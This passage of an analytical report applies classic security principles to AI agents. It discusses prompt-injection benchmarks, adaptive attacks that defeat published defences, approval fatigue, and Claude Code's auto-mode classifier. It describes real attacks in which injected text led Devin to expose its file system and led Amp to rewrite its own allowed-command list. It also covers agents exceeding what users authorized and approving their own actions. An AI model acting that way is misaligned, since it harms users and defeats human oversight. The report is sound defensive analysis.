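The case for listing what is allowed is stronger for network destinations. An attacker can register a new address in minutes, and a list of 10,000 forbidden addresses won't block it. A project that needs one code library and one code-hosting site can list those two. The restriction must also cover name lookups, because a program that can look up any address can hide stolen data in the name it looks up.

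AWS's *Design principles* advises developers to give each agent the minimum privileges for its job and to require human approval for critical actions. Such advice helps only if developers follow it, but a default also affects developers who never read the advice. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) shows how often people keep default settings. Azure's AI services come with long-lived access keys, which are dangerous if stolen because they keep working, and 97% of organizations on Azure leave that default in place. Bedrock, Amazon's comparable service, offers long-lived keys as an option, and only 17% of the organizations using it have adopted them. The two figures measure slightly different things, since an organization can leave a key in place without using it.

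### Refused work and switched-off protection

A strict default can make an agent useless, as happened in Tsai and Bagdasarian's tests with the policy that blocked every change. Users will try to turn off a default that refuses too often, and they also tire of answering frequent approval requests.

Suppose a strict list limits the loss from a hijacked agent to 10, a looser list limits it to 20, and an agent with no list can cause a loss of 100. If a quarter of users switch off the strict list, the average worst case is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 100 = 32.5. If one user in 20 switches off the looser list, the average is 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 100 = 24, so the looser default is safer. The result depends on how many people switch off each list, so a maker should measure that before choosing.

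There is little evidence on how many people remove default protections, even for older products. About a fifth of the storage buckets in Datadog's 2024 data had no barrier against public access, but the figure doesn't separate owners who removed the barrier from those who never had it. Complaints can also make a vendor withdraw a protection for everyone, as Microsoft did with its macro block in July 2022.

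Only 32% of the Amazon servers in Datadog's 2024 data enforced the protection for their credentials, but 70% had used only the safer method for two weeks and could have enforced the protection without any loss of function. An agent's owner can look for similarly harmless restrictions by having the checker spend two weeks recording what it would have refused before it refuses anything. The record will miss access that is rarely needed, such as access to the instructions for restoring a crashed server, so someone still has to identify those cases separately.

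## Keeping the trusted part small and open to inspection

Every protection described so far depends on some code being correct, such as OpenSSH's monitor, CaMeL's interpreter or the program that refuses access by default. Normal use rarely exposes mistakes in such code, so Saltzer and Schroeder relied on people inspecting it. Their principle of economy of mechanism keeps the code small enough to inspect completely, and their principle of open design lets outsiders inspect it.

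Suppose a careful reviewer gets through 100 lines of code an hour. A mechanism of 10,000 lines would take 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018), in *The Jury Is In*, put the Linux kernel at 26 million lines. The same reviewer would need about 130 years to read it, and programmers would replace much of the code before the review was finished.

Saltzer and Schroeder gave several reasons for making a system's design public. If protection depends on secret keys, many people can study the mechanism without weakening it. Sceptical users can check for themselves whether the system is good enough for their purposes. Keeping a design secret is also unrealistic once the system is widely used.

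Neither small size nor openness achieves much alone. Anyone can read the Linux kernel's source code, yet it has about ten critical exploits a year, according to a public list that Heiser (2026) cites in *seL4*. The OpenSSH flaw that Qualys reported in 2024 had been in public code since October 2020. A small but secret mechanism can stay flawed for just as long because few people can inspect it.

### 115 critical flaws in Linux

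In Linux, the file systems, network code and device drivers all run inside the kernel with full control of the machine, so a mistake in a single device driver can give an attacker control of the whole machine. A microkernel applies privilege separation to the operating system itself. It keeps only basic functions, such as managing memory and passing messages, in the kernel and runs the rest as separate programs with few privileges.

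Biggs and colleagues estimated how much difference this would make. They took all 115 Linux flaws that a public catalogue rated as critical (at least 9 out of 10) in late 2017. They imagined an operating system with all of Linux's functions, built on the seL4 microkernel and running a security-critical application that needed the network, stored files and the display. Two of the researchers independently judged how each flaw would affect the application, and the third settled disagreements. If a flaw might let an attacker run any code, they assumed that it did. Three flaws had too little documentation to judge, which left 112.

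| What an attacker could do to the application | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the flaw affects a service it does not need | 33 | 29% |
| Nothing, if mathematicians have proved the microkernel correct | 12 | 11% |
| Stop a service it uses | 19 | 17% |
| Read or change some of its data | 43 | 38% |
| As much as on Linux | 5 | 4% |

One of the 33 was an arithmetic error in a driver for wireless USB devices. On Linux, an attacker could use it to crash the kernel and possibly to run code in it. On the imagined system, the attacker would gain control of the driver and little else. One of the 12 was a flaw in how the kernel handles memory pages. Any kernel has to do this itself, so moving code out of the kernel would not have helped.

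Adding up the rows, Biggs and colleagues concluded that a verified microkernel would have eliminated 40% of the flaws and that 96% would no longer have been critical. The 96% includes 43 flaws that still exposed data. According to Heiser's blog post on the study, *Microkernels Really Do Improve Security* (microkerneldude, 2018), most of these gave control of the graphics processor to the attacker, who could then alter the screen and trick a user into typing secrets. The share of flaws that the design would have eliminated or reduced to an outage is 57%. The 96% also depends on the proof. Without it, the 12 flaws in the second row could still give an attacker the whole kernel, and the share falls to about 85% by the study's counts.

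The study's main weakness is that its raters compared real Linux flaws with a system that did not exist, an ideal design in which every service holds only the privileges it needs. They also assumed an ideal application, which had no bugs and encrypted the data it stored and sent, so that a compromised file system could withhold that data but not read it. Biggs and colleagues acknowledged that this was a best case and that most existing applications trust the whole operating system. On the other hand, they assumed that every application depends on the display, which understates the benefit for the many programs that don't need one.

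The study also counted only flaws in Linux. A system made of many cooperating services would have flaws of its own, and a reader of the blog post asked whether the design might create new ways to attack it. Heiser did not see how it could, but he conceded that builders might find it harder than expected to keep such a system strictly modular.

Heiser had worked on microkernels for about 25 years by then, and his two fellow raters were undergraduates. Agreement within such a small team is a weak check on bias. Another reader asked why two similar-looking USB flaws had received different ratings. Heiser replied more than five years after the study and said the details were hard to reconstruct. Biggs and colleagues give a margin of error of about nine percentage points, which accounts for the small number of flaws but not for mistakes of judgement. But they published their rating of every flaw,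 so an outside group could repeat the exercise.

It is hard to dispute that limiting drivers' privileges improves security. An attacker who takes over a USB driver under Linux controls the whole machine, which wouldn't happen if the driver ran as a separate program with few privileges. The size of the benefit is much less certain.

### What the seL4 proofs cover

A small kernel can still have bugs. Heiser uses a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines of code, which would mean 10 to 30 bugs in a 10,000-line kernel. He also points out that QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, three commercial microkernel operating systems, have all had critical vulnerabilities. The developers of seL4 tried to do better by proving mathematically that their kernel is correct.

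The kernel has three linked proofs. The first shows that its specification, a precise description of what the kernel should do, can enforce confidentiality, integrity and availability. The second shows that the kernel's C code does what the specification requires. The third shows that the machine code does what the C code does, which matters because the compiler that produces the machine code has hundreds of thousands of lines and probably has bugs. Together the proofs rule out whole classes of error, such as reading past the end of an array, without anyone having to list the attacks that might use them.

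The proofs also assume that the hardware works as its makers describe, and that a small amount of low-level code and the code that starts the machine are correct. They do not cover timing leaks such as those Spectre exploits. As of March 2026, they applied only when the kernel ran on a single processor core, and the proof of confidentiality for the widely used 64-bit Arm processors was still unfinished.

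Attackers can target those assumptions. One of the five Linux flaws that the microkernel would not have helped with was in a phone's touchscreen driver. The driver needed access to a shared connection inside the phone, which an attacker could use to replace the software that runs before the kernel starts. The proofs also cover only the kernel, so a file service running on seL4 could send one customer another customer's invoice even though the kernel meets its specification.

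The first proof that the seL4 kernel's C code was correct took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of code. Heiser reports that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a kernel ten times as large might take 1,100 person-years, and he considers verifying Linux infeasible. Reading time grows only in proportion to length, so economy of mechanism matters even more for proof than for inspection.

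DARPA, the US military's research agency, had professional attackers test the seL4 kernel in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). The programme's engineers rebuilt the software of a small drone and of a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. In the helicopter trials, the attackers started with control of an onboard Linux system, which ran in its own compartment, and failed to reach the flight controls from there. The trials were therefore a good test of how far an attacker could get from a compromised component, but they tested the kernel together with other parts of the software that the engineers had rewritten or restructured.

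In 2021 DARPA invited visitors to the hacker conference DEF CON to steal a drone protected by seL4, and Heiser reports that nobody managed to compromise it. This is limited evidence, since it shows only that the people who tried could not do it in the time they had.

The kernel's small size makes it hard to use. It provides no file system, networking or device drivers, and Heiser calls it "the assembly language of OSes". Most of its successful users either worked closely with its creators or hired several graduates of his university. But the carmaker NIO has used seL4 in production cars since 2024, and LionsOS, which Heiser's university builds on top of the kernel, now supplies many of the missing services for machines with a fixed job. Its driver for one network chip has 569 lines, while the Linux driver for the same chip has 4,775. Parts of the system that Biggs and colleagues had to imagine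 in 2018 now exist, so researchers could begin to count its actual flaws.

### Secret ciphers and the cost of an attack

Two well-known systems relied on secret encryption algorithms, and researchers later found serious weaknesses in both. MIFARE Classic is a contactless card that many cities and companies adopted for tickets and door passes. Researchers worked out its algorithm from the chip, and by 2008 they had found weaknesses that let them recover keys and copy cards. TETRA is a radio standard that police forces and emergency services use in many countries. Its algorithms stayed secret for decades, until the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue extracted them from a radio and announced its findings in 2023. One of the algorithms shortened its key so much that an ordinary computer could try every possibility.

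In both cases, secrecy kept away reviewers who would have reported the weakness, but it didn't stop people who were willing to take a device apart. We can't tell from two cases how often secret designs are weak, because outsiders can't examine the ones that are still secret.

The TETRA case also shows how open design helps buyers judge work factor, the effort needed to defeat a mechanism compared with the resources an attacker has. If a cipher has no shortcuts, an attacker has to search the possible keys, and each extra bit doubles their number. A machine that tries a million keys a second needs about 38 billion years to try every 80-bit key, but only 72 minutes to try every 32-bit key. A buyer who knows only the advertised key length may calculate the first figure when the second is correct, and can't tell the difference without seeing the algorithm.

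Such a calculation is impossible for most software, because nobody can predict how long an attacker will have to search for a programming error or wait for a hardware fault. Qualys could estimate that its OpenSSH attack takes about 10,000 tries only after it had found the flaw. The effort needed to find flaws also changes. AI tools now find bugs in OpenSSH, so an estimate made five years ago would probably be too high.

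### A checker that is right 99% of the time

If an AI model is the only thing protecting the invoices from a stranger's email, it is part of the trusted computing base. But it falls well short of the usual conditions for a trusted checker, because it has to read the attacker's text to judge it and is far too large and opaque for anyone to verify. Publishing the model's billions of internal numbers would open it to inspection, but people still wouldn't be able to understand it.

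Christodorescu and colleagues draw a comparison with a feature of modern processors that marks parts of memory as data so that the processor will not run them as a program. Engineers build other defences on this feature only because it works every time.

If a checker refuses 99% of bad requests, and each try is independent of the others, the chance that at least one of n tries gets through is

P(n) = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

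If a checker refuses 99% of bad requests and each try is independent, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63% over 100 tries and 99% over 500. To keep that chance below 1% over 500 tries, the checker would have to refuse about 99.998% of bad requests.

In the online shop from the earlier example, the enforcing mechanism had a 1% chance of failing in a year, and the average yearly loss was at most 6.0. Suppose the owner replaces the mechanism with the 99% checker, and one successful attack exposes everything. If attackers make 100 tries a year, the yearly chance of failure, p_T, rises from 0.01 to 0.63, and the bound on the average yearly loss rises to about 68.

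Ordinary software fails too, and a flaw in a kernel can be worse than one in a model in one respect, because an exploit for it may work every time and on every copy. But a programmer can find that flaw, correct it and confirm that the same input no longer works. Developers can retrain a model to refuse one wording and still not know whether it will refuse the next. Christodorescu and colleagues add that nobody can prove that a language model will always enforce a policy, and that attackers can search efficiently for inputs that look harmless and get through. They think provable defences built on such a model may be impossible. They suggest correcting the model with reliable information from outside, and cite SkillFence, a system that uses a person's browsing history and installed apps to catch a voice assistant's mistakes.

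The formula assumes that tries are independent, which measurements show is too pessimistic. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports how often strong attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and VentureBeat gives figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen without extra safeguards.

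| Model | Success on one try | Number of tries | Measured success | Success if tries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Over 99.9% |

A likely reason is that the test situations differ. Suppose attacks on Opus 4.5 could never succeed in 37% of the situations, and each try had a 7.5% chance of success in the rest. The average success rates would then be 4.7% for one try, 34% for ten and 63% for 100, almost exactly what Gray Swan measured. If something like this is happening, repeated tries help an attacker little in some situations and nearly guarantee success in others, so a company that deploys an agent would have to know which kind of situation its agent faces.

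### Defences tested by attackers who knew them

All these figures also depend on who is attacking. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get forbidden answers out of a model). The original evaluations reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, used plenty of computing power, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

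Several kinds of defence failed. Two defences that give the model extra instructions let through as little as 1% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, but more than 95% of the adapted ones. For a model trained to resist injections, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Of four separate detectors that look for malicious text, three failed more than 90% of the time and the best failed 71% of the time. On a subset of the tests, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants in a public competition together succeeded in all of them.

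One of the 12 defences is a direct test of open design, because it relied on attackers not knowing about one of its checks. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker did not know about the check and 95% of the time when the attacker did, so secrecy helped a little but did not stop most attacks.

These tests were demanding because the attackers could try repeatedly and, in some cases, see the detector's scores, which a stranger sending an email could not. Nasr and colleagues still see some value in detectors for stopping unsophisticated attacks. Their results provide little evidence about designs such as CaMeL, in which ordinary software enforces the limits. Those designs need tests by attackers who have studied them, and several of the evaluations described earlier used only fixed attacks.

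Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. *AutoPI* (2026) cites a study in which adapted attacks succeeded more than half the time against all eight agent defences it covered. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. An attack counted as successful only if the agent's final answer gave no sign of it. Every model failed, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

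Successful attacks in the competition rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked. The prize fund was $40,000 for 8,648 successful attacks, or less than $5 each. This suggests that the cost was low, though it isn't a true work factor because most participants were presumably not working for the money alone. Because participants could see the conversation they were attacking, Dziemian and colleagues regard the success rates as an upper limit for attacks of this kind, in which the attacker can't respond to what the agent does.

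Newer models resist prompt injection much better. Schneier on Security reports that attackers who had 15 tries succeeded against Claude Opus 5 only 2.0% of the time. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic recorded no successful attack in 129 browser scenarios. However, if each scenario counts as one independent try, a system with a true failure rate of 2.3% would also get through all 129 without a failure about one time in 20.

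A good score may also hold only against the attacker used in the test. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI built to test and train its models. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was trained against GPT-Red, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks. In Gray Swan's benchmark, the same model failed on 3.1% of single attempts, about 60 times as often. The two tests used different kinds of attack, so training may explain only part of the gap. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of a coding agent in which the attack success rate was 0.00%. A researcher then succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of tries.

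A model can still be useful as a defence. Suppose the shop keeps its original enforcing mechanism and adds a model that screens what reaches the order program, cutting the yearly chance of a takeover from 0.10 to 0.02. The bound on the expected loss falls from 6.0 to 3.6. If attackers then learn to get past the model every time, the bound only goes back to 6.0.

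## Requiring a second approval that people can use

When the shop adds a screening model to its enforcing mechanism, an attacker has to get past both. Separation of privilege applies the same idea to permission by requiring two independent conditions, or keys, before an action goes ahead. Saltzer and Schroeder credited the computer scientist Roger Needham with pointing out in 1973 that the principle was relevant to computers.

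### Two keys

A bank's safe-deposit box has two locks, with one key kept by the bank and the other by the customer. A thief who steals the customer's key still has to deceive the bank's staff, and a dishonest clerk still needs the customer's key. Saltzer and Schroeder's other example was a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people give the correct command. They wrote that once different people hold the keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to defeat the protection.

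Separation of privilege splits a single right between two holders, so that neither can use it alone. In an accounts department, for example, one employee may enter a payment, but a second must release it. Privilege separation, which OpenSSH uses, instead gives each part of a program fewer rights, but OpenSSH's monitor can still use its own rights without a second approval.

The same party must not be able to give both approvals. An agent that operates the user's screen may be able to do so by clicking the "approve" button itself.

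Let m₁ be the share of bad requests that the first check misses, and m₂ the share of those missed requests that the second check also misses. Together the checks miss

m₁ × m₂

If two checks are independent and each misses 5% of bad requests, together they miss 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, which is one in 400. But if the second check misses 90% of the bad requests the first let through, together they miss 0.05 × 0.90, or 4.5%, which is about one in 22.

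Measuring each check's miss rate separately would not reveal that the two checks miss mostly the same requests. Suppose testers send 1,000 bad requests to both checks. The first misses 50. The second also misses 50, including 45 that the first missed. Each check has a miss rate of 5%, and the testers would find the overlap only by comparing the two lists of misses.

Two checks tend to miss the same bad requests when the same thing can fool both. If two managers approve a payment after reading the same forged invoice, the second signature adds little protection, and even less if the second manager signs because the first did. Phoning the supplier, as described earlier, is a more independent second check.

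Requiring a second approval also blocks some legitimate work. If each check wrongly refuses 2% of good requests, and the mistakes are independent, the two checks together refuse almost 4%.

### When the second key is a person

In much everyday software, the second approval is a button that the user has to click. How much protection it gives depends on psychological acceptability. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted people to apply protection "routinely and automatically". That suits a door that locks behind its owner, but a user who approves a request automatically has not checked it.

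Saltzer and Schroeder also thought that people make fewer mistakes when a mechanism matches their own picture of what they want to protect. Someone who has to translate that picture into a very different language will make errors.

Android phones provided an early large-scale example. In 2011, a user installing an app first saw a list of the permissions it requested, and could either accept them all or cancel. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 users recruited through advertisements in apps. They also watched 25 other users install apps on their own phones in a coffee shop, without mentioning that the study was about security.

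In the survey, 17.5% of respondents said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. The share was almost the same in the coffee-shop sessions, where four of the 24 people whose attention the researchers could assess looked at the permissions. Another ten knew about the permissions but did not look, and the other ten did not know that the screen listed any. Three of those who knew but did not look said they used to read the list but had stopped, possibly because of fatigue, since about 90% of apps triggered a permission warning.

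Few people understood the permission warnings. Of 302 survey respondents who answered three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allowed, only eight (3%) got all three right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no incorrect one, but 53% of answers included at least one correct option. Some errors probably came from the layout, which put the permission to make phone calls under a large heading about services that cost money. About 35% of respondents knew that this permission let an app place calls, but 32% thought it let an app charge their credit card.

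Five of the 25 people in the coffee shop could describe canceling an installation because of permissions. Felt and colleagues suggested that such a minority could protect everyone else by mentioning suspicious permissions in reviews, which far more people read. That could work for an app with a million users, but not for a command that an agent composes for one person, because nobody else will see it.

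Windows shows a similar prompt when a program requests administrator rights. Motiee studied these prompts in *Towards supporting users in assessing the risk in privilege elevation* because anecdotal evidence suggested that people were not using them correctly. The prompt names the program but doesn't explain what the program will do with the rights. Someone who has just started an installer expects the prompt, and it does little to help them recognize a malicious installer.

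Later versions of Android corrected two of the faults in the 2011 screen. Since 2015, the phone has asked about sensitive permissions, such as using the camera, when an app first needs them, so the user can more easily connect the request with what he is doing. He can also refuse a permission and keep the app. These changes improved the interface, but they do not guarantee that people pay attention. Prompts from coding agents also appear when the agent needs a permission, and users can refuse them one at a time, yet they approve nearly all of them.

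### What a high approval rate shows

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for approval before running a command or changing a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published by Anthropic, reported that users approved 93% of these requests. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gave a figure of 97%, which Anthropic thought suggested that many users were approving by reflex.

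The approval rate alone can't show whether users review requests carefully. Suppose users receive 1,000 requests, five of them dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses those five and approves 99.5%. A careless reviewer might approve all five but refuse 30 harmless requests because he would have used a different command. His approval rate would be 97%, lower than the perfect reviewer's. To interpret either figure, we would need to know how many of the requests users should have refused.

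Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting a task, compared with 3% of individual requests, so they are willing to say no. But people often reject a plan because they want the work done differently, so this gap doesn't measure how well they would notice a dangerous command.

Users' settings are better evidence that approval requests are a burden. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules let any Python or JavaScript program run, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval requests turned off altogether.

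Approval rates also leave out other kinds of supervision. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new Claude Code users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let it run without manual approval about 20% of the time, while users with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, nevertheless describes the findings as more complicated than "nobody reviews anything". The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for beginners.

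This may mean that people learn to watch the agent and step in when something looks wrong. It may also be that the experienced users were heavy users who worked differently from the start. The study appeared in February 2026, and its approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

Interrupting an agent works best when its mistake develops slowly. A user who sees an agent rewriting the wrong part of a program can stop it and restore the old version. But if the agent sends a confidential file to a stranger with a single command, the user will probably notice too late to stop it.

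### One dangerous request among the harmless ones

Researchers can test whether people pay attention to approval requests by planting a dangerous one and counting how many people refuse it. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers recruited through a research company. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. They worked on a coding task in a test environment, and partway through the session the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no real effect.

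Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. About 17% of those who saw it early in a session refused, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen 50 or more requests. Some of this decline could be due to differences between testers, since those who approved quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 requests.

Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a language model acts as a classifier and decides whether each action may go ahead. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The published counts are detailed enough to work out how often the person and the classifier failed together:

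| | Person refused | Person approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

The classifier alone missed 116 commands. Requiring a person's approval as well would have reduced this only to 110, or 10.4% of the total, mainly because testers missed most of the commands too. They missed 85% of the commands that the classifier blocked and 95% of those it allowed, so the commands that the classifier missed were also harder for people to recognize. This dependence had a modest effect, since about 100 commands would have got past both even if the classifier and the testers had failed independently.

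These results are more informative than the approval rates, because every tester should have refused the planted command. But the testers were not protecting their own code and had nothing to lose, so a developer working on a live customer database might be more careful. Anthropic also ran the study itself while deciding whether to make auto mode the default, so it would be valuable for independent researchers to repeat it.

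Judging the 89% figure also requires knowing how often the classifier raises false alarms, since a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. In an earlier test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, it wrongly blocked 0.4%, which suggests that it does not block indiscriminately.

The company also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the comparison covers only flagged sessions, which may make up a different share of all sessions in each mode.

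### Asking less often

If people stop reading after 50 requests, an obvious remedy is to send fewer, for example by asking for approval of a whole plan. The user then decides once, before the work starts, and the plan describes the work in terms close to their own. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people read plans, or at least have opinions about them.

A plan can also hide the decision that the user most needs to review. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of development in a code project). The agent issued a command to delete branches from the shared server, although the user may have wanted to delete only the copies on his own computer. If the agent had first shown him a plan that repeated his phrase, he would probably have approved it without noticing that the phrase was ambiguous.

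Approving a plan restricts an agent only if software enforces the plan. In CaMeL, the plan is a program, and the interpreter runs nothing else. Most plans are ordinary prose, however, so an agent that reads a hostile web page after the user approves its plan can still do something different.

Another design requires users to confirm only serious or irreversible actions. The Frontier Model Forum recommends such confirmations because they let users catch an error before it spreads, whatever caused it. It also warns that approvals people click through may create an "illusion of oversight".

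This design needs a reliable way to recognize irreversible actions. In auto mode, changes to files inside the project skip the classifier, because programmers normally keep earlier versions and can review what changed. But whether a command is destructive can depend on the situation. For example, `git reset --hard` returns a project to its last saved version, which is harmless if there is no unsaved work but can destroy a day's work if there is. Anthropic now gives the classifier the state of the project before such a command runs.

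Some harm begins with a reversible step. For example, a malicious line added to a test file does damage only when somebody runs the tests. A system that requires approval only for irreversible actions must therefore also require it for running the changed program, which a coding agent may do dozens of times a day.

An approval request should describe the decision the person has to make. "Run `git push origin main`?" requires them to remember where that command sends the code, whereas almost any employee can answer "Make customers.csv visible to everyone on the internet?" The software that writes the question must determine the destination itself rather than rely on the agent's description, because an agent that has misunderstood the task may describe its action misleadingly.

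The third option is a fixed boundary within which the agent needs no approval. In the kind of sandbox described earlier, the user specifies which folders and network addresses the agent may use. InfoQ (2025) reports that Anthropic introduced sandboxing for Claude Code partly because of approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), sandboxing reduced approval requests by 84% in internal use.

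A session that would have produced 100 requests would then produce 16. In the experiment with planted commands, however, even testers who had seen few requests caught only about 17% of the dangerous ones. Reducing the number of requests might therefore raise a person's success rate from 5% to 17%, which is still poor. People might pay more attention to the remaining requests because they are unusual, but the experiment did not test this. Most of the protection comes from the boundary, which blocks forbidden file access even when nobody is watching.

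According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, but the agent's own file tools and any connected tool servers run outside it. Running the whole agent in a container or virtual machine restricts those too.

Setting up the boundary is also an approval, and it lasts longer than approval of a single action. If a user adds his whole home folder because one task needed one file, every later session can read that folder. The boundary therefore needs occasional review, preferably by someone who is not in the middle of a task it restricts.

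A company could combine these designs by showing the user a plan at the start, letting the agent edit and test code freely inside a sandbox with no secrets in it, and asking the user again only before publishing the result. Zhang and colleagues propose a similar division for personal data, in which the agent asks the user for a justification only when a disclosure falls outside the policy.

### A second model as the approver

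A language model does not tire after 50 requests, and in Anthropic's experiment the classifier's success rate stayed the same regardless of session length. But the agent is also a language model, so text that misleads the agent may also mislead the classifier, in which case m₂ will be high.

Anthropic tried to prevent this by giving the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. An agent therefore can't get approval by claiming that the user has already agreed. A hostile web page can't pass instructions directly to the classifier either, although it may still influence the tool calls that the classifier judges. If the page makes the agent send out a file of passwords, the classifier can recognize that as dangerous without reading the page.

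This independence has a drawback. Suppose a user says "cancel my job", and the agent tries to cancel a job with a particular number. The classifier can't tell whether the agent found that number in a reliable record or guessed it, because it isn't given the record.

The two models also read the same user instructions and can misinterpret them in the same way. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to do more than its user had authorized, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed change to shared code. The agent might treat that vague request as permission to overwrite the project's history, and the classifier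 might make the same mistake.

The user would not make that mistake if he read the request, because he knows what he meant. He may not know whether the destination is public or how many computers a command affects, but software can look those things up. An approval system can therefore use software to establish the facts and ask the person only about his intention.

How a system combines its checks matters as much as their independence. Auto mode's classifier works in two stages. A fast filter examines each action, and a slower stage reconsiders whatever the filter would block. On the 52 cases, the fast filter alone missed 6.6%, while the two stages together missed 17%. The miss rate rose because the second stage can release an action that the first would have stopped, but never examines an action that the first allowed. Either stage can therefore approve an action by itself, whereas a two-key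 design would require both to approve it. Anthropic accepted the higher miss rate because the second stage reduced wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4%, and users would probably have turned off a classifier that refused one harmless action in 12.

An outside test gives some idea of m₂ for another product. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test coding agents on 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten times each. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access to the computer, and 5.83% of the time when a reviewing model checked its actions. The reviewer let through about 31% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI released a newer reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the current figure may be lower.

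In the same test, no attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence of the classifier's effect, because attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without it. At that rate, fewer than one success would be expected in 720 attempts. To measure the classifier's effect, researchers would need to use either attacks that regularly fool the agent or, as Fokou and Meng's team did, a script that makes harmful tool calls in the agent's place.

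Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* still recommends running auto mode in an isolated environment. A sandbox is likely to fail for different reasons than the agent or the classifier. An ambiguous request can mislead both models, but it doesn't change which files the kernel lets the agent open.

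## Incidents and practice in deployed agents

Benchmarks test an agent against attacks chosen in advance. Attacks on real products, and accidents inside the companies that build them, show how agents handle problems that weren't selected for a test. These incidents are harder to interpret because the public hears mainly about the failures.

### Eleven attacks sorted by principle

Christodorescu and colleagues describe 11 attacks on agents that people were already using, including ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Claude Code, and name the security principles that each attack violated. Their case descriptions give these totals:

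| Principle | Attacks that violated it |
|---|---|
| Secure information flow | 11 |
| Least privilege | 6 |
| Complete mediation | 4 |
| Tamper resistance of the trusted computing base | 3 |
| "Human weak link" (deceiving whoever operates the system) | 1 |

The totals add up to 25 because one attack can violate several principles. The paper's summary table doesn't match its descriptions of two attacks, and using the table would change each of the last three figures by one.

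One of the least-privilege cases involved Devin, a coding agent that had a tool to make programs reachable from outside while it tested them. The tool could expose anything on the agent's machine. Hostile instructions on a web page led Devin to publish its whole file system and send the address to the attacker. Christodorescu and colleagues suggest limiting the tool to a range that only someone outside the sandbox can change, although the right range may depend on the task.

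Another attack targeted Amp, a coding agent that could edit its own settings file. The file listed the commands that Amp could run without asking, and injected text could make Amp add commands to the list. The check on commands still worked, but it relied on a list that the attacker had changed. This breaks Anderson's condition that a reference monitor must be tamper-proof. The repair is easier than in Devin's case because ordinary file permissions can stop an agent from writing to one file.

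All 11 attacks violated secure information flow, since each began with text that came from someone other than the user. A category that covers every case cannot help a designer choose between measures. Christodorescu and colleagues picked the cases to illustrate a variety of vulnerabilities rather than sampling them at random, and co-author Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, had discovered most of them.

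The figure for least privilege lacks a comparison group, so it is less informative than it looks. If nine in ten agents hold more privileges than they need, about ten of any 11 attacked agents would hold too many, even if excess privilege made no difference to whether attacks succeed. To learn whether it does, researchers would have to count the violations in agents that attackers tried and failed to exploit. Reviewers may also call a privilege excessive because an attacker abused it, even if the task required it.

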